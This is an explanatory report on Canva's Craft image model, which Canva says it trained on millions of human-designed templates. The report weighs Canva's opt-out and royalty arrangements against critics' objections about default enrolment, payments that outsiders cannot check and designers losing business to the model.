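# Canva Craft and the human-designed templates it was trained on

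## What Canva said about Craft and its training data

Canva Craft is an image generation model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Canva, an Australian company that runs an online design tool, released it on 22 October 2026. The company said it had built the model itself and trained it on millions of design templates made by people. Many of those people are outside designers who earn royalties from Canva. The training claim sets Craft apart from other image generators, but it also raises the question of what those designers agreed to.

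### Canva, its templates and the people who make them

Melanie Perkins, Cliff Obrecht and Cameron Adams founded Canva in Sydney in 2013 to make design easy for people with no design training, according to 송 (2026) in *캔바, 디자인용 자체 이미지 모델 ‘크래프트’…구도·글자를 먼저 설계한 뒤 그린다*, a report for the Korean news site Wikitree. Canva claimed 260 million monthly users and $3.5 billion in revenue for the end of 2025. Most people know it for social media graphics, but Gordon (2026) reported in *Canva's productivity push is starting to gain traction* that users had also made 4.5 billion presentations and 1.4 billion documents.

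Canva offers templates, which are ready-made designs for items such as posters, menus, slide decks and social posts that users can edit instead of starting from a blank page. A café owner can pick a menu template, type in the dishes, replace the photograph and print the result. This works because Canva stores a template as separate layers, so changing one leaves the others alone. In the menu, the heading is text with a font, a size and a position, the photograph sits in its own frame, and the coloured band behind the prices is a shape.

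A flat image has no such layers. Everything in it, including the heading and the coffee cup, is part of one grid of coloured dots. Changing a price means painting over it or making the picture again. Forrester's *Canva Recasts Itself As An AI Platform For Enterprise Work* explains that businesses care because marketers get a first draft from generative AI quickly but find the rounds of review painful, and they want to replace a picture or reword a headline without rebuilding everything around it.

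Canva's library also includes elements, which are the individual photos, illustrations, icons and shapes that designers place in templates. One template can therefore contain the work of several people.

Canva's own staff make some of the templates. Others come from Canva Creators, outside contributors who supply templates or elements in return for royalties. Canva groups them into Template Creators, who are mostly graphic designers; Element Creators, who include photographers, illustrators, typographers and people who make video or audio; and Specialty Creators, who have knowledge of a niche, such as teachers who produce classroom material. Users who only edit templates, such as a café owner changing a menu, are not Creators and earn no royalties.

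Creators' income depends on how much people use their work. Canva advises them to promote their templates on Instagram, on Pinterest and in newsletters, because more exports (finished designs that users take out of Canva) can increase their earnings. The Contributor Agreement, Canva's contract with its Creators, sets the terms, and Canva can tighten them. Canva's *Updates to Our Contributor Agreement (Jan 2026)* (2026) confirmed that the company expects Template Creators to submit templates, which makes them look more like freelance suppliers with an ongoing obligation than hobbyists. Under its *Contributor Quality and Participation Standards*, Canva may limit a Creator's submissions, pause their account or remove them from the programme if they fall short in two consecutive review cycles.

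### How engineers train an image model

Training usually has two stages. In the first and much larger stage, pretraining, the model learns general patterns from a big dataset, typically pictures paired with descriptions. In diffusion, a common method, engineers add random noise to each picture and have the model predict how to remove it, using the description as a guide. After each wrong prediction, the training process slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. After enough rounds, the model can start from pure noise and a new description and produce a new picture. The results depend heavily on what the dataset contained. If it held few menus, for example, the model will tend to put the prices in odd places.

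Post-training comes next and uses less data and more human attention. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers continue the training on a smaller set of good examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces images, which are scored by people or by a second model trained on people's preferences, and the training shifts the model towards the kinds of images that scored well. A designer's taste can influence the model at this stage even if none of the designer's own work is used. For example, someone who always prefers the poster with the readable headline pushes the model towards readable headlines.

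The distinction matters for Craft because "trained on templates" could describe either stage. A single template presumably has little influence among the very large number of examples in the pretraining data, but it could have much more in a small, hand-picked tuning set.

### The launch

Canva announced Craft on its official account on 22 October and, as 송 reported, called it the first frontier model made specially for design. The industry uses "frontier" for its most capable current models. Mirchandani (2026) covered the launch the same day in *Canva enters the AI image generation race with Craft*. Europa Press' *Canva introduce su propio modelo de generación de imágenes* (2026) gave Friday 23 October as the date it became available. Time zones probably explain the difference, since the afternoon of the 22nd in California is already the morning of the 23rd in Sydney.

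All Canva users got access to the model through Dream Lab, Canva's image generator. Developers got access through a public API, which lets other software send requests to it. Canva also plans a connection to AI assistants; Europa Press named ChatGPT and Gemini.

Craft makes images at up to 2K resolution, roughly 2,000 pixels along the longer side, in more than 30 aspect ratios, so one model can make images for square posts, wide banners and tall phone screens. Canva says the model can write text in 55 languages. Text matters more in a design tool than in a landscape generator, because a poster with a misspelt headline may be unusable.

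The model has two parts. A planning model reads the user's request and decides which objects appear, their relative sizes, what should catch the eye first and where the words go. A rendering model then turns that plan into the image. Canva told reporters that it chose this structure to improve typography, control and instruction following. 송 links the choice to ordinary commercial work, in which an advertisement needs the product in a certain spot, a readable headline and empty space for a call to action. General-purpose image models can fail at such jobs. Open Magazine, which 송 cites, mentions smeared letters, misplaced objects and small edits that also alter parts the user wanted to keep.

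Craft still produces a flat image. A user who wants layers runs the image through Magic Layers, a Canva tool that converts pictures into editable designs.

Craft is most safely described as the first image generation model that Canva has made publicly available under its own name, the description Hale (2026) gives in *Canva launches Craft*. Europa Press called it Canva's first foundational model, meaning a large general model on which a company can build many products. But The Letter Two's *Canva’s New Design Model and AI Assistant* (2025) had already described a foundational model that Canva built from scratch and presented in October 2025. Danny Wu, Canva's head of AI products, said at the time that the earlier model was meant to get away from static images that nobody can easily edit. Canva also bought Leonardo, a company with its own image models, in 2024. Leonardo researchers worked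 on Craft, according to an AI Insider report that 송 cites.

Canva's AI features had proved more popular than its executives expected, Gordon reported, and the cost of running them forced the company to cut its revenue growth forecast to 20%. Perkins, the chief executive, said in August that Canva had depended too much on frontier models and that the average AI task cost too much. Canva released Craft about ten weeks later. EconoTimes' *Canva Launches Craft Image Model That Plans Layouts Before Rendering* (2026) adds that Canva is developing two faster versions to lower the cost of each image. Canva also feared rivals. Obrecht, the chief operating officer, had told Fortune (2026) in April, "If we're not going to disrupt ourselves, then we're going to be disrupted." These concerns explain why Canva wanted its own model, but not why it trained that model on templates.

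### The statement about the templates

Europa Press, citing the statement in Canva's newsroom, reported that Canva described Craft as "created and trained from scratch" by its research team, Canva Research, using millions of human-made templates, all from Canva's content library. 송 lists the kinds of design as posters, presentations, menus, infographics and social media posts, many of them text-heavy.

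"From scratch" normally means that the engineers did not start from another company's finished model. If Canva used the phrase in that sense, Craft had to get its general knowledge of pictures from Canva's own pretraining, which suggests that the millions of templates were pretraining data. This is an inference, because none of these reports breaks down the data by training stage.

"Millions" is also vague, since it could mean three million or ninety million. "Made by people" appears to exclude AI-generated templates, but it doesn't distinguish between Canva employees and freelance Creators. The mention of the content library is more informative because it suggests the templates came from Canva's published stock rather than users' private designs.

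Reporters also differ on the role of photographs in the training. 송 reports Canva as saying that the training did not centre on photographs, so it may have included some. EconoTimes made the stronger claim that the examples came from designed materials rather than photographs. 송's version is safer to rely on because 송 attributes it directly to Canva, and because templates often contain photographs.

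Canva said that after training Craft on the templates, it post-trained the model with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, drawing on feedback from professional designers. Designers and researchers also compared Craft with leading models in more than 25,000 pairs of images. 송 reports those comparisons as an internal evaluation, so they should not be counted as training data without further evidence. Designers contributed to Craft in at least two ways, by making the templates and by giving feedback on the model's output, though they may not have been the same people.

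Open Magazine, as relayed by 송, gives the launch coverage's fullest explanation of why Canva used templates. A photograph shows what a finished scene looks like, but a template also shows typography, spacing, alignment, and how pictures and words fit together on a page. On a poster for a bakery sale, for example, the designer puts the discount in the largest type so that people see it first, the address in small type at the bottom, and the bread to one side to leave room for the headline. A photograph of the bread would show none of these decisions. JJ Fiasson, who leads Canva's work on generative AI, similarly claimed that Craft excels at jobs where the layout and text have to be perfect.

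This reasoning is plausible whether or not Canva trained Craft on layers, because even a flat picture of the bakery poster would show a model where the headline sits. Layers would add more exact details, such as the font, the type size and the order in which the shapes overlap. The launch reports do not make clear whether Canva trained Craft on layers, on flat pictures of the finished templates or on both.

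In their launch coverage, Europa Press, 송 and EconoTimes all say that people designed the templates used to train Craft, but none reports Canva saying whether those designers had any say in the training or received anything for it. This omission does not prove that Canva lacked permission. The Contributor Agreement lets Creators opt out of AI training, and in 2023 Canva promised $200 million in content and AI royalties over three years.

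### Where views part

Some of the disagreement about Craft is factual, over which templates Canva used and whose work was in them. A Creator can't tell from the phrase "millions of templates" whether a particular design was among them.

Permission and pay are also in dispute. Canva can cite a contract, an opt-out and a royalty fund. These amount to consent only if designers who never opted out can be said to have agreed. Judging whether the pay is fair would require Canva to disclose the sums.

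Craft may owe its layouts mainly to the templates, as Canva's pitch implies, or it may owe them more to the planning model and the designers who judged its output. If the templates contributed most, the people who made them have a stronger claim to a share of what Craft earns.

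## Canva's case: creators can refuse and are paid

Canva defends its training data by pointing to the contract, the opt-out and the royalty fund. Many companies that built image models offered artists none of these. They copied pictures from the open web, and the artists found out later, if at all.

Canva's executives have made this argument since October 2023, three years before the company released Craft. They were talking about earlier AI tools, but the argument seems to apply to Craft too, because Canva's 2023 promises covered its "proprietary AI models" and Craft is one of those.

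### The comparison with scraping

Scraping means using software to collect material from websites, usually without asking permission. LAION, a German non-profit, built image datasets this way, and Stability AI used such data to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. Both were sued, and *Keeping the Internet Human* (Hollich, 2026), written for Creative Commons, a non-profit that publishes free copyright licences, lists the outcomes. In LAION's case, a German court accepted that non-profit research bodies can lawfully scrape works to build AI datasets. In Britain, the photo agency Getty Images failed to show that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy, because the model does not store copies of works.

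These rulings make Canva's arrangement look generous. In some countries, a company that scrapes may owe artists nothing, while Canva let its Creators refuse and promised to pay them. Canva also had a practical reason to be careful, since other rulings went against AI companies. Hollich includes a German decision that OpenAI infringed copyright by storing song lyrics in its model and reproducing them.

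A month before Canva announced its payments, hundreds of Australian writers learned that their work was in a dataset that Meta had reportedly used to train an AI model, according to Startup Daily's *Canva earmarks $200 million in royalty payments for new AI platform* (2023). The novelist Richard Flanagan called it "the biggest act of copyright theft in history". Startup Daily compared Canva's scheme to the payments that writers and artists get from Australia's Copyright Agency, which collects licence fees on their behalf. The comparison is fair because in both cases people are paid from a shared fund instead of negotiating a price for each use.

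Canva has not always been able to distinguish itself so clearly from companies that scrape their training data. In *Creating OERs & Canva Gen AI Features*, a guide for people who make free teaching materials, the University of Edinburgh credits Canva with efforts to train on content it has permission to use, but points out that Canva's AI features also rely on open-source models from partners. It concludes that the legal status of the images and templates these features generate is uncertain. If Canva built both parts of Craft from scratch and trained them only on its own library, this objection doesn't apply to Craft, and people who care where a model's training data came from have a reason to prefer it to the Canva tools that use partners' models.

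### Who can refuse

At first, Creators had to fill in a form to opt out of AI training. Since 14 January 2026, Canva has also let them opt out in their Privacy Settings. Canva's rival Adobe has no opt-out for the people who supply its stock library.

Canva can also argue that it gave Creators notice before using any of their work, whereas photographers whose pictures are scraped into a dataset get no warning. *Canva's new AI tools automate boring, labor-intensive design tasks* (Weatherbed, 2023) reports an interview with the technology site The Verge in which Cameron Adams, Canva's chief product officer, said the company had not trained Magic Studio, the set of AI tools it was launching that week, on Creators' data. Canva was first changing its agreement with Creators, who would then have 30 days to refuse. It would leave their work alone during that time and treat silence as consent afterward.

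### Why users' private designs follow another rule

Canva also promises its ordinary users full control of the material they upload, but this promise doesn't cover templates. In its Subscription Agreement, Canva (2025) separates these uploads, called "Customer Material", from "Licensed Content", which Canva and other providers supply for use in designs and which includes Creators' templates. A café owner who puts a photograph of her dining room in a menu template controls the photograph but not the template. The Creator who supplied the template decides whether Canva may train on it.

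Affinity, a design software maker that Canva bought in 2024, told its customers by email that year that Canva trains AI on users' content only with their permission, and that users are opted out by default. In the same email, Affinity said separately that Canva had committed to compensate Creators if they allowed training on their work. The Terms of Use are consistent with this account. The Phoblographer quotes a clause that allows AI training only if users opt in through their privacy settings. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, records another clause from an August 2026 version, which gives Canva a royalty-free licence to use people's content to provide the service to them.

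People who test Canva's unfinished AI features are an exception, because they accept separate terms that let Canva train its models on data from the test. BAA Atlas' *Does Canva (Magic Studio) train on your data?* contradicts what Affinity told its customers, claiming that the AI-training settings are on by default for Free and Pro accounts. Canva's own terms deserve more weight than an outside tracker's summary, but users who care about this may want to check their settings.

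The dispute has little bearing on Craft if Canva took the training templates from its published library, as it says. The rule for private designs doesn't protect Creators either. Their only protections are the Contributor Agreement and its opt-out.

### How a template normally earns money

Canva pays Creators their ordinary royalties from a pool, which it calculates each month and divides according to use. According to a Canva help page for Creators, a template is used when a design is downloaded, printed or presented, whether on the free plan or on Pro, a paid plan. For elements, only Pro uses count. The pool grows with Canva's subscription revenue, and Canva keeps the monthly figures confidential. The help page dates from when Canva had 85 million users, so the details may have changed.

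Suppose, for illustration, that Canva puts $1 million into the template pool one month and users download, print or present templates ten million times. If every use counts equally, each is worth ten cents, and a Creator with 5,000 uses earns $500. If total uses double the next month and the pool stays the same, the same 5,000 uses earn $250. Creators' income therefore depends on how often other people's templates are used, as well as their own.

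This is still a better deal than many designers get. A designer who sells a logo for a flat fee earns nothing more when the client reuses it, but a Creator with a popular template keeps earning while people use it. The pool is tied to subscriptions, so Creators as a group also gain when Canva grows.

However, a template earns no ordinary royalty when engineers train a model on it, because nobody downloads, prints or presents it. A café owner who gets a finished menu from Craft may never open a template. Without a separate payment, Creators could supply the training data for free and then lose business to the model.

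### The Creator Compensation Program

The $200 million that Canva promised in October 2023 includes such a payment. In its press release, which Photofocus reproduced, Canva named the scheme the Creator Compensation Program and described the money as "content and AI royalties". Weatherbed and Startup Daily both described the whole sum as money for designers who let Canva train on their work, but "content" royalties could include ordinary royalties too. Canva did not publish a split, so the AI share could be most of the sum or a small part of it. Startup Daily calculated that the full sum, spread over three years, came to about 3.9% of Canva's annualised revenue at the time.

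Creators who take part receive an initial payment for training on work already in the library, then monthly payments for as long as Canva uses the work. Adams told The Verge that the amount depended on factors including "the level of contribution to our content library" and how many times the content "has been used".

He may have meant use by people making designs on Canva, which seems more likely because Canva already counts that kind of use every month. The AI payment would then depend on a template's popularity, and a successful poster template would earn both ordinary royalties and money from the programme. If he meant use in training, a template that nobody opens could earn as much from the programme as a popular one.

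Adams also told SmartCompany, an Australian business site, that the programme's royalty pool was "aligned with AI creations", so Creators who signed up would earn money as people used Canva's AI tools. Together, his two accounts suggest that AI use determines the size of the pool, while each Creator's contribution and popularity determine their share. Canva has not published a formula, so this is an inference. If it is right, the programme addresses the problem of the café owner who never opens a template, because her AI-generated menu would still add something to the pool.

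A pool is also more practical than paying designers for each image, though it is cruder. A model trained on millions of templates doesn't copy one of them each time it makes a poster, and it is hard to work out which ones influenced the result, so Canva would struggle to identify which designers to pay.

### How executives have defended the arrangement

Robert Kawalsky, then Canva's head of product, said that creators "play this critical role in making AI possible" and "should be compensated fairly for that", but he did not say how much would be fair (Fuentes, 2023, *Canva launches new AI-powered design apps, $200-M fund to pay creators*). He added that Canva built its proprietary models only with licensed content. Kawalsky was accepting that the people behind the training data have a claim to payment, a principle that many AI companies have fought in court.

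Duncan Clark, who leads Canva's European business, defended the arrangement during a British dispute over AI and copyright. According to City AM's *Canva’s AI gambit rekindles the human cost debate*, Elton John had accused the government of enabling "theft" by letting technology firms train on artists' work without approval or payment. Clark replied that Canva was different because a large community makes its content and has always had a share of the revenue. He said AI gave Canva a chance to extend that system by letting template creators opt in to training.

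Kawalsky and Clark both used the words "opt in", and Startup Daily reported that Melanie Perkins, the chief executive, made a similar pledge. Adams gave The Verge a more precise and less flattering account, in which Creators are enrolled by default and have to ask to leave.

In October 2025, The Letter Two asked Danny Wu, Canva's head of AI products, why anyone would pay for designers' work on Canva when AI could generate something similar. Wu granted that it was "understandable to be a bit nervous", but argued that AI extends what creative people can do and lets professional designers produce work much faster. He also pointed to the $200 million fund, which he said pays royalties to designers who consent to having their work used to train AI.

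Wu's point about speed is a reasonable answer for a freelance designer with clients. It is weaker for Template Creators, who can't submit templates generated with Craft because Canva does not permit AI-generated content in its library, a rule it restated in January 2026. The fund is the better answer for them, but its value depends on whether Canva is still paying.

### What happened when the three years ran out

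The three years, counted from the announcement on 4 October 2023, ended on 4 October 2026, eighteen days before Canva released Craft. PetaPixel's *Canva Adds New AI Tools with Magic Studio* noted at the start that it was unclear whether the payments would continue after the three years.

Canva does not appear to have announced a renewal of the programme or a replacement, published a total for what it has paid, or tied any payment to Craft. SmartCompany reported in 2023 that the programme would last two years, which would have ended it in October 2025, but the press release said three years, and Wu was still citing the fund on 30 October 2025. Canva did not mention AI royalties in its January 2026 notice to Creators about the new opt-out setting.

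Canva's page about Canva Shield, a collection of safety and privacy tools, is poor evidence that the company has renewed its funding for creators. In April 2026 Canva was still promising there to commit more than $200 million to creators "over the coming years". The text was probably left over from an earlier date, because it listed 230 million users, while Canva had claimed 260 million for the end of 2025.

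The timing helps Canva's case in one respect. Canva had to train Craft before releasing it, so much of the training probably took place while the programme was running. Creators who stayed in it could have been receiving monthly payments while Canva trained the model on their templates.

Craft's earnings, on the other hand, come almost entirely after the three years. The wording of the 2023 promise favours Creators here, because Canva attached the three-year limit to the $200 million but said the monthly payments were for "continued use" and gave no end date for them. A Creator could reasonably take this to mean that the payments last as long as Canva uses a model trained on their work. Canva could equally take it to mean that they last only as long as the fund, and it has not publicly said which reading it accepts.

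## The critics' case: inclusion by default and payments no outsider can check

Canva's defence depends on its claims that its Creators agreed to AI training and that it pays them for it. Critics can doubt both claims while accepting that Canva treated designers better than the companies that scraped the web did. Canva counted Creators as willing if they said nothing, and it has published too little about the payments for outsiders to check them. Few people have made this case about Craft in particular, and most of the evidence comes from October 2023 press coverage and Canva's own terms.

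### The 2023 enrolment

In its 2023 press release, which Philstar Tech reposted, Canva said it would pay Creators who "consent" to having their work used for training. It then promised Creators the choice to "opt out", and in the next sentence offered money to those who "opt into" training. Even a careful reader could have misunderstood whether Canva would use the work of Creators who ignored the announcement, which an opt-out arrangement allows and an opt-in arrangement does not.

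Some press coverage was wrong or unclear about the default. Plagiarism Today's *Canva Launches New Suite of AI-Powered Design Tools* said that Creators would have to opt in, when in fact they were included unless they opted out. Perkins's pledge, as Startup Daily reported it, gave the same wrong impression. Weatherbed reported the default correctly, based on what Adams said, but The Verge still updated her article early on 5 October, the day after the announcement, to clarify that Creators would need to opt out.

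Plagiarism Today specialises in copyright and copying. If a specialist site got the default backwards, some Creators probably did too.

The arrangements Perkins and Adams described differ only for Creators who never decided whether to let Canva train on their work. One might be a designer who uploaded forty wedding invitations in 2021, earns a few dollars a month from them and no longer reads Canva's notices. Under the arrangement Perkins described, Canva can't train on the invitations until she says yes. Under the one Adams described, her failure to respond lets Canva train on them once the 30-day notice period is over. Canva does not appear to have said how many Creators never decided.

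The executives may have used "opt in" loosely, to mean "take part". There is no evidence that they meant to mislead anyone. But a Creator who believed Perkins had good reason to do nothing, and Creators who did nothing were enrolled. Clark was still using the phrase long after The Verge's clarification.

Outsiders also had to trust Canva about its training data. Plagiarism Today noted in 2023 that Canva had ruled out using user and Creator data but had not otherwise disclosed where or how it trained its in-house tools. MetaStellar's *Canva sets up a $200 million artist compensation fund* added that Canva would not guarantee that every training image was fully licensed. That seems to conflict with Kawalsky's statement that Canva built its proprietary models only with licensed content, unless Canva's refusal was about the partners' models it also offered.

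### Why the default matters

In a hypothetical group of a hundred Creators, twenty would gladly let Canva train on their work, twenty would refuse, and sixty never read the notice. Canva would get the work of eighty people with an opt-out but only twenty with an opt-in, even though their opinions are the same in both cases. Canva's statement that most Creators take part is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of what most Creators want.

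The opt-out default also gives Canva less reason to explain its terms well or to improve them. If Canva needed a yes from the sixty, it would have to persuade them, perhaps with a clearer explanation or more money. With an opt-out, it already has their work, and any Creator who learns more about the programme might leave.

Even a Creator who reads everything and dislikes it may stay. Suppose she withdraws fifty templates from a training set of millions. The model will be about as good without them and will still compete with her, but she'll have given up the AI payments. So it makes sense for her to stay in a programme she wishes Canva had never started. An opt-in wouldn't fully solve this, because many reluctant Creators would agree for the same reason, but it would at least let them hold out for better terms first.

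One familiar complaint about opt-outs is much weaker against Canva. The complaint is that artists have to track down every AI company separately, and that no opt-out reaches the copies of their pictures on other people's websites. Canva has a contract with each Creator, trains on its own library, and uses one form to cover all of a Creator's work there.

Canva can add that it gave notice, charges nothing for refusing and pays those who stay. But a Creator who refuses forgoes the AI royalties. Payment leaves a designer who never saw the notice better off than she would be without it, but it doesn't show that she agreed.

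Canva's decision to include Creators' templates by default is harder to defend given how it treats other users. It trains on ordinary users' private designs only if they opt in, and in the terms that The Phoblographer quotes, it promises not to train on content from Canva for Education at all. Creators get the weakest protection, though their work is probably the most useful of the three for teaching a model about design. Canva could answer that private designs may contain personal information, while Creators publish templates for strangers to use. That would explain why it is more careful with private designs, but not why it couldn't have asked Creators to opt in too.

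Pexels, a free stock photo site that Canva owns, also tells contributors that their uploads may be used to create and train AI models, including for generative AI projects across Canva's products. It describes this notice as transparency about what its already broad licence allows.

### The January 2026 agreement

Canva introduced the opt-out setting in January 2026 as part of a wider revision of the Contributor Agreement. It described the setting in one sentence of its notice, next to an item about tax, sanctions and financial crime, and said it was for "Creator Brands". The notice did not define that term, so an individual designer might reasonably wonder whether the setting applied to her.

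Canva also told Creators that if they kept their templates or elements published, "we'll take it that you're okay with the changes". As in 2023, Canva treated inaction as consent. A Creator who rejects the new agreement has to take her work down and stops earning ordinary royalties from it.

Critics should distinguish rejecting the agreement from refusing AI training, because a Creator can accept the new terms, leave every template online and still opt out of training. Companies also routinely change their online terms this way. Canva's change is more uncomfortable because the same revision introduced the quality standards, under which Canva regularly reviews how content performs in the library. A designer who relies on this income, and could lose it by falling short of those standards, is in a poor position to dispute the terms.

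In the notice, Canva did not explain how opting out affects a model it has already trained, such as Craft. Training mixes each template's influence with that of millions of others across the model's internal numbers, so engineers can't remove what the model learned from one template as easily as they can delete the template from the dataset. The dependable remedy is to retrain the model without that template, which is slow and costly, and few companies would do that for one designer.

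An opt-out made today might keep a template out of Craft's successor but leave Craft unchanged. If Canva then stops the monthly payments, the Creator loses her income from the training without having anything removed from the model. If Canva keeps paying for as long as the model is in service, she is much better off. Canva's public statements are compatible with either policy. Until Canva clarifies which applies, the 30 days in 2023 look more important than they did at the time, because refusing before training protects a designer far better than refusing afterward.

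### What the payments come to

Canva's $200 million commitment is less generous than it sounds, because it is spread over three years, at about $66.7 million a year, and probably includes some ordinary royalties. Canva says on its Canva Shield page that it is committing the money "including through a leading AI royalty programme", which suggests that AI royalties are only part of the total.

Nobody outside the company knows what share of the money goes to AI royalties, so any figure for a single template is a guess, but it can still show the scale. If a tenth of the money went to AI royalties and one million templates shared it equally, the AI pool would be about $6.67 million a year, and each template would earn $6.67 a year, or 56 cents a month. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

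| Share of the $66.7 million that is for AI | One million templates | Three million templates | Ten million templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.67 | $2.22 | $0.67 |
| 50% | $33.33 | $11.11 | $3.33 |
| 100% | $66.67 | $22.22 | $6.67 |

*Illustrative yearly AI royalty per template, if all templates earned the same.*

A Creator with 200 templates would make about $1,333 a year in the first case, and about $133 if ten million templates shared the same tenth. Canva says it trained Craft on "millions" of templates, so the column for one million probably overstates the payments. The table also leaves out the photographers and illustrators who supply elements and would take part of the money. Canva would not pay everyone equally, since Adams said contribution and use affect the amounts, so a few popular Creators may earn far more than these averages and a typical one less.

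Small payments can be fair, since one template among millions adds very little to a model and the Creator had already made it for another purpose. But the figures suggest that, for most designers, the AI royalty couldn't replace a substantial income from templates if that income shrank.

Canva's revenue has also grown a lot since it fixed the amount. In 2023 it was taking in about $1.7 billion a year, a figure that Fast Company Middle East's *Canva goes all in on AI with its new Magic Studio tools* also gives, and the yearly $66.7 million was 3.9% of that. *Canva debuts a new suite of agentic tools* (Gordon, 2026) reported revenue of $4 billion for 2025. The same yearly sum would be 1.7% of that, or 1.9% of the lower figure of $3.5 billion that Canva has also claimed. To keep the share at 3.9% of $4 billion, Canva would have had to pay about $157 million in 2025.

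This comparison uses the amount Canva promised, and it may have paid more. The ordinary royalty pool grows with subscription revenue, so the actual total could have risen well above $66.7 million by 2025. Canva could show how much it paid by publishing the total.

Canva also benefits from owning its models. In April, Gordon reported the company's claim that its AI services were 30 times cheaper than comparable frontier models. The claim predates Craft, but Canva is seeking similar savings with the new model. If the templates helped make a cheap in-house model possible, critics can fairly ask whether the templates' designers receive any of the savings. Nothing Canva has published suggests that the AI royalties rise when its computing costs fall.

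Creators themselves would struggle to check their payments. If a creator receives $12 for AI training in a given month, the pool may have been small, many people may have shared it, or her templates may have counted for almost nothing. To find out, she would need to know the size of the pool, what Canva counts and how much of it everyone else had. Canva keeps the monthly figures for its ordinary pool confidential, and PetaPixel pointed out when the programme launched that it was unclear how Canva would distribute the new money. This doesn't show that Canva underpays anyone, but it does mean that people who call the pay fair or unfair are mostly guessing.

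### Losing business to the model

Canva's ordinary royalties pay designers when people use their templates. *Canva's AI-Enabled Template Moat*, by the investment research firm Sacra, attributes the library's growth to a cycle in which more users meant more possible royalties for designers, who published more templates, which attracted more users. Craft could weaken this cycle if people like the café owner stop opening templates. Magic Layers makes it easier for them to switch to Craft because they can still edit what it gives them.

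Canva's own plans give users less reason to browse for templates. In its announcement of Canva AI 2.0, carried in The Agile Brand Guide's *Canva Unveils Canva AI 2.0, Reimagining How The World Designs and Works*, the company says it once replaced the blank page with millions of templates. It now describes a conversational platform that takes teams from an idea to a finished result in one place. Templates may remain part of that process, but users can start by describing what they want.

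How much Creators would lose depends on how Canva sets the royalty pool. In the earlier invented example, a pool of $1 million a month is split across ten million uses, so each use is worth ten cents. If Craft replaces a fifth of those uses and Canva leaves the pool alone, the remaining eight million are worth 12.5 cents each. A Creator whose uses fall from 5,000 to 4,000 still earns $500. A poster designer whose uses fall from 5,000 to 2,000 earns only $250, while a teacher whose worksheets keep all 5,000 uses earns $625.

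Under these rules Craft would move money between Creators without reducing the total. The people whose templates Craft imitates best, presumably those who make posters, menus and social posts, would earn less. If Canva cut the pool because people were using fewer templates, Creators as a group would earn less. Since the pool is confidential, Creators might have trouble telling which had happened.

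Canva can reply that Craft may attract new subscribers, which would enlarge the pool, and that many people who want an AI image would otherwise get it from a rival that pays Creators nothing. Both points are reasonable. Craft has been out for only six weeks, and Canva has published no figures on whether its users open fewer templates, so the loss is unconfirmed. But designers bear most of the risk, and they can't reduce it much by opting out.

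### Canva's ban on outside training

Canva trained Craft on its templates but does not let other companies train AI on them. Its *Usage policy* covers partners who connect their software to Canva through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI assistants operate other programs. These partners may not use Canva's data, outputs or design structures to train, fine-tune, evaluate or improve outside AI models. They also may not use software to analyse a template, take it apart or replicate it outside Canva, and they may not expose its "layout logic". *Prohibited use*, a companion page for developers, bans AI training on any resource they reach through the connection.

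This looks like a double standard. Canva evidently considers a template's structure valuable enough to keep from competitors, yet it treated a designer's silence as permission to train on the same templates.

The ban is easier to justify than the comparison suggests, though. Canva has a contract with its Creators and promised to pay them, while an outside company that harvested templates through the connection would have no agreement with the designers and owe them nothing under Canva's scheme. Creators who dislike AI training have reason to welcome the ban. It covers only what partners obtain through Canva, so it doesn't by itself stop a designer from licensing her original files to another AI company.

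A smaller but more awkward detail is that Canva's usage policy forbids partners to fetch users' designs in the background by default, for a daily summary, for example. They must make this "explicitly opt-in". The rule protects users' private material, so the situations are not identical. Still, Canva clearly understands the difference between asking people first and letting them object later, and it requires others to ask first when they collect the data.

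### What Creators have said about Craft

No organised group of Creators appears to have objected to Craft since its release. The most visible complaints about AI on Canva have been about the tools and the images they produce. On 19 November, four weeks after the launch, Washenko (2026) reported in *Canva will let users switch off most generative AI* that Canva was introducing settings to remove most generative AI from its app. Foley (2026), in *Design software Canva's latest advance is an 'AI off' switch*, saw this as overdue recognition of a backlash.

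According to gen-ai.news' *Canva Adds Toggle to Disable Generative AI Features* (2026), the toggle turns off image generation through Canva's chatbot and Magic Expand, which extends photographs beyond their edges. The background remover and Magic Grab, which moves objects within a picture, remain available because Canva regards them as editing aids. Users also see less AI-generated material in the content library, although Collins (2026), in *You can now turn off AI content and features on Canva*, warned that some may still get through. The library evidently already contains AI-generated work alongside that of human designers, even though Canva bars Creators from submitting AI-generated work.

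These settings control what people see and which tools they can use. A Creator who turns them on still has to opt out separately to withdraw her templates from training.

The lack of protest over Craft could mean most Creators are content. Some may like the extra money, however little it is, or expect AI to bring Canva more customers. Others may not want to quarrel with a company that can limit their submissions, and many may not have heard how Canva trained the model. Creators also have no way of knowing whether Canva used their own templates, which makes it difficult to complain.

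## Which templates were used, and whose work is inside them

Creators can't look up whether Canva trained Craft on their templates, because the company hasn't published a list. It has given the number of templates only as "millions". Its launch statement covers the source of the templates and the kinds of design, but little else.

| Question | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Where did the templates come from? | Canva's content library |
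| How many were there? | "Millions" |
| What kinds of design? | Posters, presentations, menus, infographics and social media posts, among others |
| When did designers make them? | Not disclosed |
| How many came from Creators, and how many from Canva's staff? | Not disclosed |
| Did Canva remove the work of Creators who opted out? | Creators can opt out, but Canva has not described how it applied their refusals to Craft |
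| Did Canva use other data? | Photographs were reportedly not the focus of the training; nothing more is known |

Computerworld wrote in October 2025 that Canva would also say little about how it had used customer content to train its previous design model.

The split between Creators and staff matters because an employer normally owns what its employees make at work. Canva wouldn't need staff designers' permission to train on their templates, or owe them royalties. The dispute over the opt-out probably concerns more than a small part of the training data, since Sacra attributes much of the library's growth to outside designers.

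### Half a million or several million

Sacra also puts the template library at more than 500,000 designs. Canva claimed "millions of templates" in the April 2026 announcement that The Agile Brand Guide carried, and again when it released Craft. Canva couldn't have taken millions of templates from a library of half a million, so either Sacra's figure is too low or the two companies are counting different things.

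Sacra's figure may come from an earlier year, even though it appears next to Canva's user numbers for 2025. "More than 500,000" is also only a minimum.

The difference could also come from what counts as a template. If engineers turn each slide of a twelve-slide presentation into a picture, one design gives them twelve training examples. Canva might count a poster in English, Spanish and Korean as three templates, or a sale announcement in square and tall formats as two. Suppose the library holds 500,000 designs, made up of 100,000 ten-page presentations and 400,000 single-page designs. That makes 1.4 million pages. If every page exists in three languages, the same designs make 4.2 million.

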